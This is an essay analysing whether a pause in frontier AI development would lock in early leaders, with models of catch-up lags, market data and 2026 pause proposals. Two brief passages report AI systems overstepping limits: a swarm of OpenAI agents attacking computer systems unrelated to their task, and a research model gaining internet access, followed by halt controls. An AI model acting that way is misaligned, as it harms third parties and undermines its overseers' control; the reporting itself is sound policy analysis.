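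Some people reject the premise that future generations should carry so much weight. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces the idea that extinction matters far more than ordinary harms to Bostrom's earlier essay *Astronomical Waste*. One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's new paper cited a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which people didn't judge extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Bostrom argued separately that voters and governments usually give little weight to people not yet conceived. Habryka answered that governments already plan decades or centuries ahead for the climate and nuclear waste. The best delay can change even if people value their descendants less than themselves, as the example of giving up a tenth shows.

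### Who may take the gamble

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks the calculation also leaves out who gets to decide. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, but not of everyone, because that would amount to a ban. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000.

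In reply to a similar complaint from Kulveit, Bostrom argued that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision whoever makes it. A surgeon can work out a patient's odds and still leave the choice to the patient. This answers the charge that the calculation is illegitimate, but it doesn't justify a company making the decision for everyone else.

A pause also raises a problem of consent. Bostrom reckons that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and a majority vote for delay would overrule any of them who wanted to take the risk. Unlike a fatal launch, however, a pause can be reversed later by a majority, though too late for those who die during it.

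### Acting on unknown probabilities

All these formulas depend on the risk from AI, which nobody knows. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Averaging over the possible risks gives an answer, but small differences in those risks can change it a lot. In Jones's first model with log utility, society should run the AI for 40 years if the annual risk is known to be 1%, and not at all if it is known to be 2%. If the two seem equally likely, society should run it for seven or eight years.

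Jones later considered how much to spend on reducing the risk, a question that depends less on the risk's exact size. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person.

In his main example, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If society also values a number of future people equal to today's population, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP.

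To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with risks between 0% and 2% and a wide range of assumptions about how well spending works. With no weight given to future generations, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the simulations it was at least 1%, or about $300 billion a year in the United States. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was too low or money did too little to reduce it.

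Jones chose the ranges, so the simulations don't remove the uncertainty. They do show that substantial spending makes sense under a wider range of assumptions than either running the AI for decades or never switching it on. But Jones assumes AI development goes ahead, so the results don't settle whether to pause. The case for pausing as well as spending is stronger if safety research needs time that extra funding can't replace.

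Another way to handle unknown risk is to let tests determine the launch date. In Bostrom's version, the risk could be anything from 1% to 99% when AGI arrives, and a dangerous system is more likely to fail each test. Developers launch sooner after a run of passes and later after failures. In one scenario, the average wait is about five months for a system that starts with a 1% risk and more than five years for one that starts at 95%.

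Bostrom's tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. In Jones's single gamble with $\gamma$ at 2, the highest acceptable risk from an AI that brings 10% growth without longer lives is 4.9%. It would be hard to show with these tests that a system's risk was below that limit.

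## Why an early lead lasts or fades

A pause entrenches a leader only if the lead would otherwise have shrunk sooner. Judging the lock-in claim therefore requires knowing how long leads last without a pause, which differs greatly among companies that build AI, firms that use it, and countries.

### How revenue buys computing power

Most of the cost of a frontier model comes before the first sale. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) cite an estimate that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and another that such spending had been growing about threefold a year. Running a finished model costs far less, and the same model can serve accountants, doctors and programmers. The developer with the most customers can therefore spread its training costs over more of them and afford to spend more on its next model.

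The number of developers that can stay at the frontier is roughly

$$n = \frac{\Pi}{F}$$

where $\Pi$ is the industry's yearly profit before training costs and $F$ is what one developer must spend to keep up. With $60 billion of profit and a $10 billion bill, there is room for six. If the bill then triples each year while profit only doubles, after two years the figures are $240 billion and $90 billion, which leaves room for two. If both triple, there is still room for six. Korinek and Vipra couldn't tell which would grow faster. They point out that many online platforms went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before a shake-out left one or a few dominant companies, so today's rivalry between AI developers may not last either.

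A popular model doesn't guarantee a company a strong position, because other companies may own the data centres it runs on. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users soon after its launch, but by one estimate it cost OpenAI $700,000 a day to run. According to CSET, Microsoft agreed in January 2023 to invest $10 billion in cash and computing credits. In return, it became OpenAI's only cloud supplier, got a licence to use OpenAI's models, and was to take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered the investment. Microsoft got such good terms, despite ChatGPT's popularity, because it had the data centres.

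Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the cloud market in early 2024. Switching away from one of them is expensive because their systems aren't compatible and some charge customers to move data out. This kind of lead looks much harder to erode than a lead in AI models.

### Data, habit and distribution

CSET also worries about a loop in which a better tool attracts more users, whose data make it better still. Korinek and Vipra accept that the loop exists but note that user data aren't the main source of improvement. They also cite work by Joshua Gans showing that data can favour the company that is behind if each extra batch improves the tool less than the one before. For example, a developer may learn a lot from the first thousand complaints that its tool invents tax rules, but the next million will mostly repeat them.

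In work before their paper *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy* (2025), the economists Hagiu and Wright distinguished learning across users from learning within one user's history. A chatbot learns across users when it improves for everyone after seeing many tax letters. It learns within one user's history when it remembers how a particular accountant likes to address her clients. A rival's chatbot would have to learn her preferences from scratch, which gives her a reason to stay even if the rival's model is slightly better.

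How much better a rival product must be to win a leader's customers depends on the cost of switching. That cost protects the leader from a small price cut much better than from a clearly superior product. Suppose a firm pays $30 a month for each of its twenty accountants to use an AI tool, or $7,200 a year. A rival that charges 20% less would save the firm $1,440 a year. If each accountant needs two hours at $50 an hour to set up the new tool, switching costs $2,000, which the firm wouldn't recover within the year. But if the rival's tool also saves each accountant one more hour a month, the time saved is worth $12,000 a year and the firm should switch.

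Many customers can use several suppliers at once. A software company can send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to the best model. Flat subscriptions discourage individuals from doing this. Korinek and Vipra suggest services that offer several developers' models for one fee, and common technical standards for business users.

Distribution can help a follower as much as a leader. Google made its Gemini model the default assistant on its Pixel phones, Microsoft built OpenAI's models into its office software, and Meta put its own models into WhatsApp. At the end of 2023, products based on OpenAI's models, including Microsoft's, accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, compared with 7% for Google's. By October 2026, Google's Gemini app had over a billion monthly users, according to its parent company Alphabet. OpenAI had reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September. OpenAI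 is still ahead, because its monthly total can't be smaller than its weekly one, but Google is much closer than it was in 2023. This comparison sets user counts against shares of spending, so current spending figures would be a better test.

### How followers catch up

When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4. One was Elon Musk's xAI, which had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

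An early lead can fade partly because better algorithms let followers match the leader's performance with less computing. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot, was trained with a little over a quarter of the computation used for GPT-4. It scores 148 on Epoch's index of capabilities, compared with 126 for the first GPT-4. It also slightly outscores xAI's Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and may have used more than 80 times as much computation, although Epoch labels that estimate speculative.

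A follower can catch up more directly through distillation, which means sending a large number of questions to a stronger model and training its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers. It isn't clear how much of the catching up depends on distillation. Reuters reported in November 2026 that an American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The extent matters because distillation can bring a follower close to the leader, but the follower then has little left to copy.

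Open-weight models let a newcomer skip the expensive first stage of training and adapt somebody else's model. This lowers the cost of entering the market, though CSET warns that a dominant company may give a model away to attract developers to its own products. Mark Zuckerberg has said this is partly why Meta opened its Llama models.

Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company briefly held first place on a popular chatbot ranking in March 2024. But experts like to work where there is plenty of computing power, so newcomers often have to pay more to hire them. Experts can also leave a challenger for an incumbent. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, alongside a $650 million licensing deal.

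### How far behind the followers are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models are behind proprietary ones. He takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored as high. By this method, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

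Such lags depend heavily on the test. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026, but its *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber skills and about seven for judging photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar result on cyber skills. *How far behind are open models*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, finds a much longer lag on tests with secret questions.

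| Followers and leaders | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models | General index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| American open-weight and closed models | The same | 6 months |
| Open-weight and closed models | General index, average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Open-weight and closed models | Cyber skills (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models | Cyber skills (UK institute, in Semafor) | 4–7 months |
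| Open-weight and closed models | Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | 4–6 months |
| Open-weight and closed models | Private benchmarks (the same) | 8–10 months |
| Chinese and American models | General index, average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months |

The shorter estimates of the lead may be too low if they rely on public tests. Developers can prepare for questions that are already online, and some questions end up in the training data by accident. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that 60% of it uses private questions or answers. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best model overall grew from 3 points to 12. Harder tasks may explain some of the increase, but a customer who relied on public scores would probably overrate the followers.

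Raschka's lag figures also grow between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind 29 days later, because no better open-weight model had appeared. If a new one came out every three months and was always 64 days behind at launch, the lag would average about 109 days. Developers may also have stronger models that they haven't released, in which case the gap between the laboratories is larger than the gap between their products.

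Sources disagree about whether China still lags the US in AI. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as finding that the gap "has effectively closed", with American and Chinese models trading the lead since early 2025 and Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. But on Epoch's index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have lagged by four to 14 months.

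The 2.7% is hard to interpret. On a ranking based on users' votes in late 2024, the top model was also just under 3% ahead of the next, so users could be expected to prefer its answer 55% of the time. Such a narrow lead reflects performance in everyday chat more than in hard research or programming. Epoch's seven months seems the better guide to the frontier, and Stanford's figure may be closer to what an ordinary user would notice.

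The gap could also widen. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as their developers face export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### If AI speeds up AI research

Korinek and Vipra worry most about a loop in which the developer with the best internal models uses them to build the next ones faster. In 2024 they cited Google's statement that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and the share at leading developers is now much higher.

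The loop can widen the gap in capability without making the lag longer. Suppose each developer's rate of progress depends only on how good its own models are. A follower six months behind then reaches each stage six months after the leader, however fast both are improving. But if capability doubles every year, a leader at 100 is 29 points ahead of that follower, and a year later, at 200, it is 59 points ahead.

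The lag can grow only if the leader has something the follower won't have at the same stage, such as more chips or customers who pay for a bigger training run, and it can shrink only if the follower is able to copy. The launch lags in Raschka's data show no clear trend. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. So, judging by public releases, the loop hasn't yet made open-weight models fall further and further behind in time.

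But a lag of a few months could become decisive if progress gets fast enough. If a developer could do in six months what now takes several years, it might win most of the market, or gain a more dangerous kind of power, before a follower catches up. Past lags can't rule this out, since future progress may be much faster.

### What first place is worth

The lead among the top American AI developers changes often. In January 2026, OpenAI was first on the Artificial Analysis index, with Google and Anthropic within two points of it (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*). Google was first in February (The Decoder, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*), and Anthropic was first on 1 September (24/7 Wall St., *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index*, 2026).

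On 27 October Anthropic was still first, one point ahead of OpenAI. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead the next day, though only selected users had access to it. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic regained the lead by releasing Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65. In all, the lead changed at least four times in eleven months.

The ranking also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis changed its index in September and again in October, so Fable 5.2's score of 65 doesn't mean it is worse than Fable 5.1, which scored 66 on an older version. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a different set of tasks, but calls it bad at software engineering.

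Prices show how quickly a lead loses its value. OpenAI cut the price of generating a given amount of text with its GPT-4 models by 92% in less than 20 months. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Three weeks earlier, GPT-6 Astra had been one point behind the top model.

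The best model isn't necessarily getting cheaper, though. Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than the model before it. The leading developer can charge a premium, but only for a few months, and it must keep funding new models to stay ahead. Two and a half years of this competition have produced a small group of developers that take turns in first place and a larger group that follows them.

### Firms that adopt early

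An accounting firm that buys AI tools early pays more for worse tools than a rival that waits a year. The rival also avoids spending that year on prompts that are unnecessary with the new model.

Some of what the early firm learned will still be useful. At the software company that doubled its output, gains grew as developers used AI more, so a late starter would need some time to catch up. The data and cloud systems that some firms built for remote work also later helped them adopt AI. But ChatGPT use accelerated in early 2026 at both old and new OpenAI business customers, which suggests that years of practice aren't essential.

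Even a short head start can have lasting effects if the firm uses it to win customers. Suppose the early firm cuts its fees for a year and attracts ten clients, each worth $5,000 of profit a year, and a tenth of those who remain leave each year. Ignoring discounting, these clients are worth

$$\frac{10 \times \$5{,}000}{0.10} = \$500{,}000$$

over time, even if the rival is just as productive from the second year on. The lasting advantage then comes from the clients' reluctance to change accountants.

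There is little direct evidence on whether early adopters of generative AI stay ahead. Simple comparisons of early adopters with others mislead, because firms and workers that were already productive tend to adopt first.

The closest precedent is the adoption of machine learning in the 2010s. Tania Babina and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), found that American firms that invested more in AI staff grew faster, mainly by launching new products, and that this growth was concentrated among firms that were already large. They found no clear gain in productivity. Those firms had to hire scarce specialists, but anyone can now subscribe to a chatbot, so an advantage that comes from the tool alone should be easier to copy. New products, reorganised work or loyal customers could give a firm an advantage that lasts for years, and large firms are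 better placed to gain one.

### Countries that build and countries that use

China's position as a builder of AI depends on many companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. If one of the Chinese developers runs out of money or chips, another can take its place as the closest follower. This makes Chinese competition more persistent, though it doesn't by itself mean that a Chinese developer will win.

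Being the first to build better models may also matter less than it seems. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. A manufacturer that wants to sort invoices may be happy with a model three months behind the best, especially if it can run that model on its own machines.

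For countries that mainly use technology, there is evidence from the past two centuries. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied the spread of technologies including steamships, telephones and the internet. They distinguish how late a technology arrives in a country from how intensively people use it once it arrives. A country with a telephone in every room gets much more out of telephones than a country with one per village, though both have them.

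Comin and Mestieri found that the gap between rich and poor countries in how soon they get new technologies has narrowed greatly, while the gap in how intensively they use them has widened. In their model, late arrival explains much of the growth in the income gap between countries in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity of use explain much of it in the twentieth.

AI clearly fits the first half of this pattern. Chatbots reached most of the world almost at once, without countries having to build factories or railways. The second half is harder to test. Microsoft's estimates show use growing at almost the same proportional rate in the Global North and South. But they count a person as a user after a single visit to a chatbot, so they mostly measure how many people use AI rather than how much they use it.

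A better test would compare how much work people do with AI in each country and whether firms there have reorganised around it. Weak infrastructure, a lack of skills and other obstacles that held back earlier technologies also apply to AI, so the intensity of use will probably diverge again. The resulting lead could last for decades, and it would belong to countries that use AI well, whether or not they build it.

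### Which leads last

On present evidence, having the best model is the shortest-lived advantage. First place can last only days, and followers reach a given level of capability within about three to ten months. ChatGPT's lead in users has lasted four years, although Google has narrowed it. Control of data centres and of the software through which people reach AI has changed hands least. National differences in how intensively people use a technology have been the slowest of all to close.

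The claim that a pause would lock in early leaders assumes that others would catch up without one. Followers do quickly match the leaders' older models, which is enough for a hospital that needs a model as good as last spring's. But it's doubtful that followers would catch up with the leaders' newest models. At least by Epoch's measure, no Chinese model has led since 2023, and a gap that stays at seven months still matters to a government that fears a rival with the strongest AI.

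## What a pause does to the distance between leaders and followers

Followers catch up by copying the leader's models, hiring its staff and finding algorithms that do more with fewer chips. A pause narrows the gap if followers remain free to do this, but can preserve it if they are stopped as well. Whether a pause would entrench early leaders therefore depends on whom it stops, and the proposals of 2026 differ a lot on that.

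### A follower six months behind

An illustration with made-up numbers makes the difference easier to see. Take a leader whose models improve at a steady pace, and a follower that closes a share $\lambda$ (lambda) of the gap each year. If $G$ is the gap, measured in months of the leader's normal progress, and $t$ is time in years, then

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = 12 - \lambda G$$

Each year, the leader's progress adds 12 months to the gap and the follower's catch-up removes $\lambda G$ months. The gap is steady when $G = 12/\lambda$, so a follower that always trails by six months has a $\lambda$ of 2.

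If a six-month pause stops only the leader, the 12 drops out and the gap shrinks to

$$6\,e^{-2 \times 0.5} \approx 2.2 \text{ months}$$

If a pause stops only the leader, the six-month gap shrinks but doesn't reach zero, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. A follower that could keep up its old pace without a leader to copy would catch up just as the pause ended. If the pause stops both of them, the gap stays at six months.

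A cap on new models can be worse for the follower. Suppose the regulator sets the limit three months of progress below the leader's existing model, but lets the leader keep selling that model because it came first, an exemption known as grandfathering. The follower reaches the limit in about four months and then has to stop. It is closer to the leader than before, but neither it nor a newcomer can catch up while the rule lasts, so the leader remains the only supplier of the best model.

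The gap can also grow if the leader stops releasing models but keeps training them, and the follower can copy only what the leader has released. After six months, the follower would be 2.2 months behind the leader's public model but 8.2 months behind its private one, which would be six months better.

The gap would be wider still if the private models sped up the leader's research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR recently estimated Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. At double speed, six months of private work would put the leader about 14 months ahead, measured at the old pace.

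| Rule that lasts six months | Gap when it ends | Gap a year later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Only the leader stops training | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Everyone stops training | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| New models must stay three months below the leader's exempt one | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| The leader trains at its normal pace but releases nothing | 8.2 | 6.3 |

A year after the rule ends, every gap is heading back to six months, because $\lambda$ is assumed never to change. So for a pause to create a lasting lead, either the rule has to stay in force or the pause has to leave followers permanently worse at catching up. If $\lambda$ fell from 2 to 1.5, for example, the gap would settle at eight months.

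### Money and chips during the pause

The equation leaves out what companies earn during the pause. Suppose everyone stops training for six months. The leader makes $1 billion a month from its existing models after running costs, and the follower makes $100 million. If they save all of it, the leader ends the pause with $6 billion and the follower with $600 million. If the next training run costs $3 billion, the leader can pay for two immediately, while the follower needs outside investment or another two years of income to pay for one.

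Without the pause, the leader would have spent that $6 billion on training to move further ahead. After the pause, it can spend the money all at once. If it has stockpiled enough chips to work at twice its old pace for the first six months, the gap grows from six months to 9.8 months. If the follower has also stockpiled enough chips to double its catch-up rate, $\lambda$, the gap stays at six months.

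Nora Belrose's fear of a sudden jump is most plausible when a general freeze ends and one company has far more chips than the rest. A pause that also limited purchases of the hardware used for large training runs would reduce this danger.

A pause could set the follower back further, because a company that can't launch anything new has trouble attracting investors. The leader needs them less.

If the pause stops only the leader, it favours the follower financially. As the follower's model approaches the leader's in quality, customers can switch to it for a lower price, and the leader's income falls. AI prices have dropped quickly whenever several companies could offer the same quality, so a paused leader might not have much income to save.

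### Whom the 2026 proposals would bind

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The letter wouldn't slow anyone down by itself. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324.

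Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no company wants to slow down alone, and quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." In the illustration, a leader that stops alone for six months loses almost four months of its lead, but none if the follower stops too. The follower gains most by carrying on while the leader stops. Each therefore has a reason to keep going, even if both would be safer if they stopped.

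The US government was already holding up releases. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. This gave followers some time to match the models on sale, but the restrictions, as reported, applied to release and did not stop the two companies from training better models.

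In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the letter. He wrote that pausing had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 AI was speeding up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety.

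Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that none of this meant halting model training.

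He also wrote that coordinated pacing needn't sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That is hard to reconcile with the illustration. A limit on frontier companies preserves the order among them, but it lets everyone else, including smaller American developers and the whole Chinese industry, catch up unless something slows them too.

Amodei wants to limit China's progress with export controls on chips. In the illustration, this means reducing China's $\lambda$ while America reduces its speed. In July Anthropic also called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", though it said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Both measures would probably keep followers behind longer than a temporary slowdown would, because they directly restrict the means of catching up and needn't end when the slowdown does.

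In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a five-part law for frontier companies: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and powers to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model in its own AI research.

This waiting period targets private improvement, the one case in the table where the gap grows. Unlike grandfathering, it also favors followers over leaders. A company that trains a model no better than its rival's hasn't advanced the frontier, so it could use the model immediately, while the leader would have to wait.

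A leading company that accepted the wait alone might lose first place. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the rule's effect with a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The delay exceeds 60 days because the company has to wait again with each new generation of models. It isn't longer because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock call four months too little, since Amodei himself wants to gain a year or two. But four months is also about as long as the typical lead of one American frontier company over another.

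Anthropic has promised to wait only 14 days, which delays superintelligence by 37 days in the same model. Olle Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the offer left him nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might take AI to the dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would then gain 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each one.

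A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was much milder. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A power that hard to use would rarely slow leaders down or lock followers out.

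| Proposal | Whom it would slow | Who would be exempt | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nobody yet | Everyone, until governments agree on something | No date |
| Amodei's September plan | Frontier companies in democracies, then perhaps other countries | Developers behind the frontier | No date in the outline |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period, November | A company with a much stronger new model | Companies whose models don't advance the frontier | After 60 to 90 days, then again with each such model |
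| Anthropic's own waiting period | Anthropic | Everyone else | After 14 days, then again with each such model |
| Leaked bill, October | A company whose model a court blocks | Everyone else | Depends on the court |

None of these proposals would let the leader keep a model while forbidding followers to build one as capable. They could still entrench the leader, because the cost of complying with a rule can burden followers.

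### Would a slowdown make the big companies bigger?

Critics told NPR that slowing AI development at the largest companies could strengthen their power just as many others are trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). But if only the largest companies slow down, smaller ones can catch up more easily. For the critics to be right, the slowdown must also restrict smaller firms, or the largest companies must use it to stop competing.

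David Sacks accused AI companies of wanting to form a cartel. Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that he also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends its regulator to its own purposes. The cartel charge has some force, because rivals that agree to delay better products are limiting competition, whatever their reasons, and could use the same meetings to fix prices. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

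Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a different complaint. He believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. He thinks Amodei has consistently asked for government rules that favour Anthropic, because they would require everyone to do the testing that Anthropic already does.

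Such a rule can favour big companies even when it applies to all. If tests and audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.2% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion and 10% if it earns $200 million. Amodei's law would cover only frontier companies, which limits the problem. But a newcomer that reaches the frontier would have to pay the full cost just as it becomes a serious rival.

Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would be independent. Bank supervisors have power because the government sends them. He writes that evaluators at an AI company might earn a fifth as much as the person at the next desk, and would eventually apply for that person's job. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

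The early evidence is mixed. METR, the kind of evaluator Amodei had in mind, said in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast the company's research was speeding up, which is evidence that Anthropic hasn't captured it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redaction may well have been sensible for safety, but it also protected Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

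The timing of Anthropic's appeals has raised suspicion. Scientific American noted that an earlier call for a pause came days after the company filed confidentially to go public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% on the morning of the November announcement. Investors evidently didn't think the six-week training delay would cost the company much. They may have expected regulation to protect it, or they may have liked that it seemed careful, but we can't tell which from one morning's trading.

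Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission. Other details of his November outline are harder to explain as self-interest. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with the law to protect a company from lawsuits. An incumbent trying to keep out competitors would ask for the opposite on both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points. He is less impressed by Anthropic's general record, writing that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

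Mowshowitz is also sceptical of Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which a leading company sets an example on safety and others copy it. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The illustration includes this effect. When the leader stops for six months, the follower's own pace falls from 12 months of progress a year to 4.4, because it runs out of things to copy. If real followers depend on the leader that much, a leader can slow the field by stopping alone, but it would lose most of its lead.

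### What the pauses of 2026 did

Two leading companies have stopped some of their work. One of them, OpenAI, announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on 18 August. It then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

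The second pause delayed OpenAI's work on its strongest models by at most 11 days, and by less if its staff used the time well. OpenAI's position barely changed. In late October it was one point behind Anthropic, then the leader, on the Artificial Analysis index. This is weak evidence, since the models on sale in October reflected training from before the pause. But 11 days is short compared with the usual gaps between companies, and no follower appears to have overtaken OpenAI because of the pause.

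Anthropic's delay is longer and narrower. The company postponed the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that customers keep the current models and that more than 100 technical staff are moving from frontier work to projects such as alignment.

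*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the full passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He would be right if everything had stopped. In the illustration, a complete six-week stop cuts a three-month lead over an American rival to 1.9 months and a six-month lead over a Chinese rival to 4.8 months.

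But the AI Futures Project estimated that delaying Anthropic's bigger run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Eli Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). In the group's view, smaller-scale research continues during the delay, Anthropic can apply what it learns to the bigger run, and other developers haven't stopped. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, the delay would gain a month at most.

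If it is roughly right, the six extra weeks themselves add very little safety and reduce Anthropic's lead very little. Reassigning the hundred staff may matter more than the delay.

The company has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This pause matters most for lock-in because, after its 14-day wait, Anthropic can use a new model in its own research while customers and rivals can't use it at all. The effect is small if the release pause lasts only a few weeks, but over several months the distance between Anthropic and its followers could grow even as it appears to shrink in public rankings.

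### Countries outside the agreement

China's average lag of seven months on Epoch AI's index corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 1.7. If American developers stopped for six months and China's didn't, the lead would fall to three months. If the Americans instead worked at half speed for a year, the lead would fall to about four months, unless export controls or a crackdown on distillation also slowed China down.

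Lifland thinks a domestic slowdown isn't enough, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than the American lead. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Using the illustration's figures, a six-month attempt would shrink the American lead by four months, and the United States would regain most of that within about a year if the old pattern resumed.

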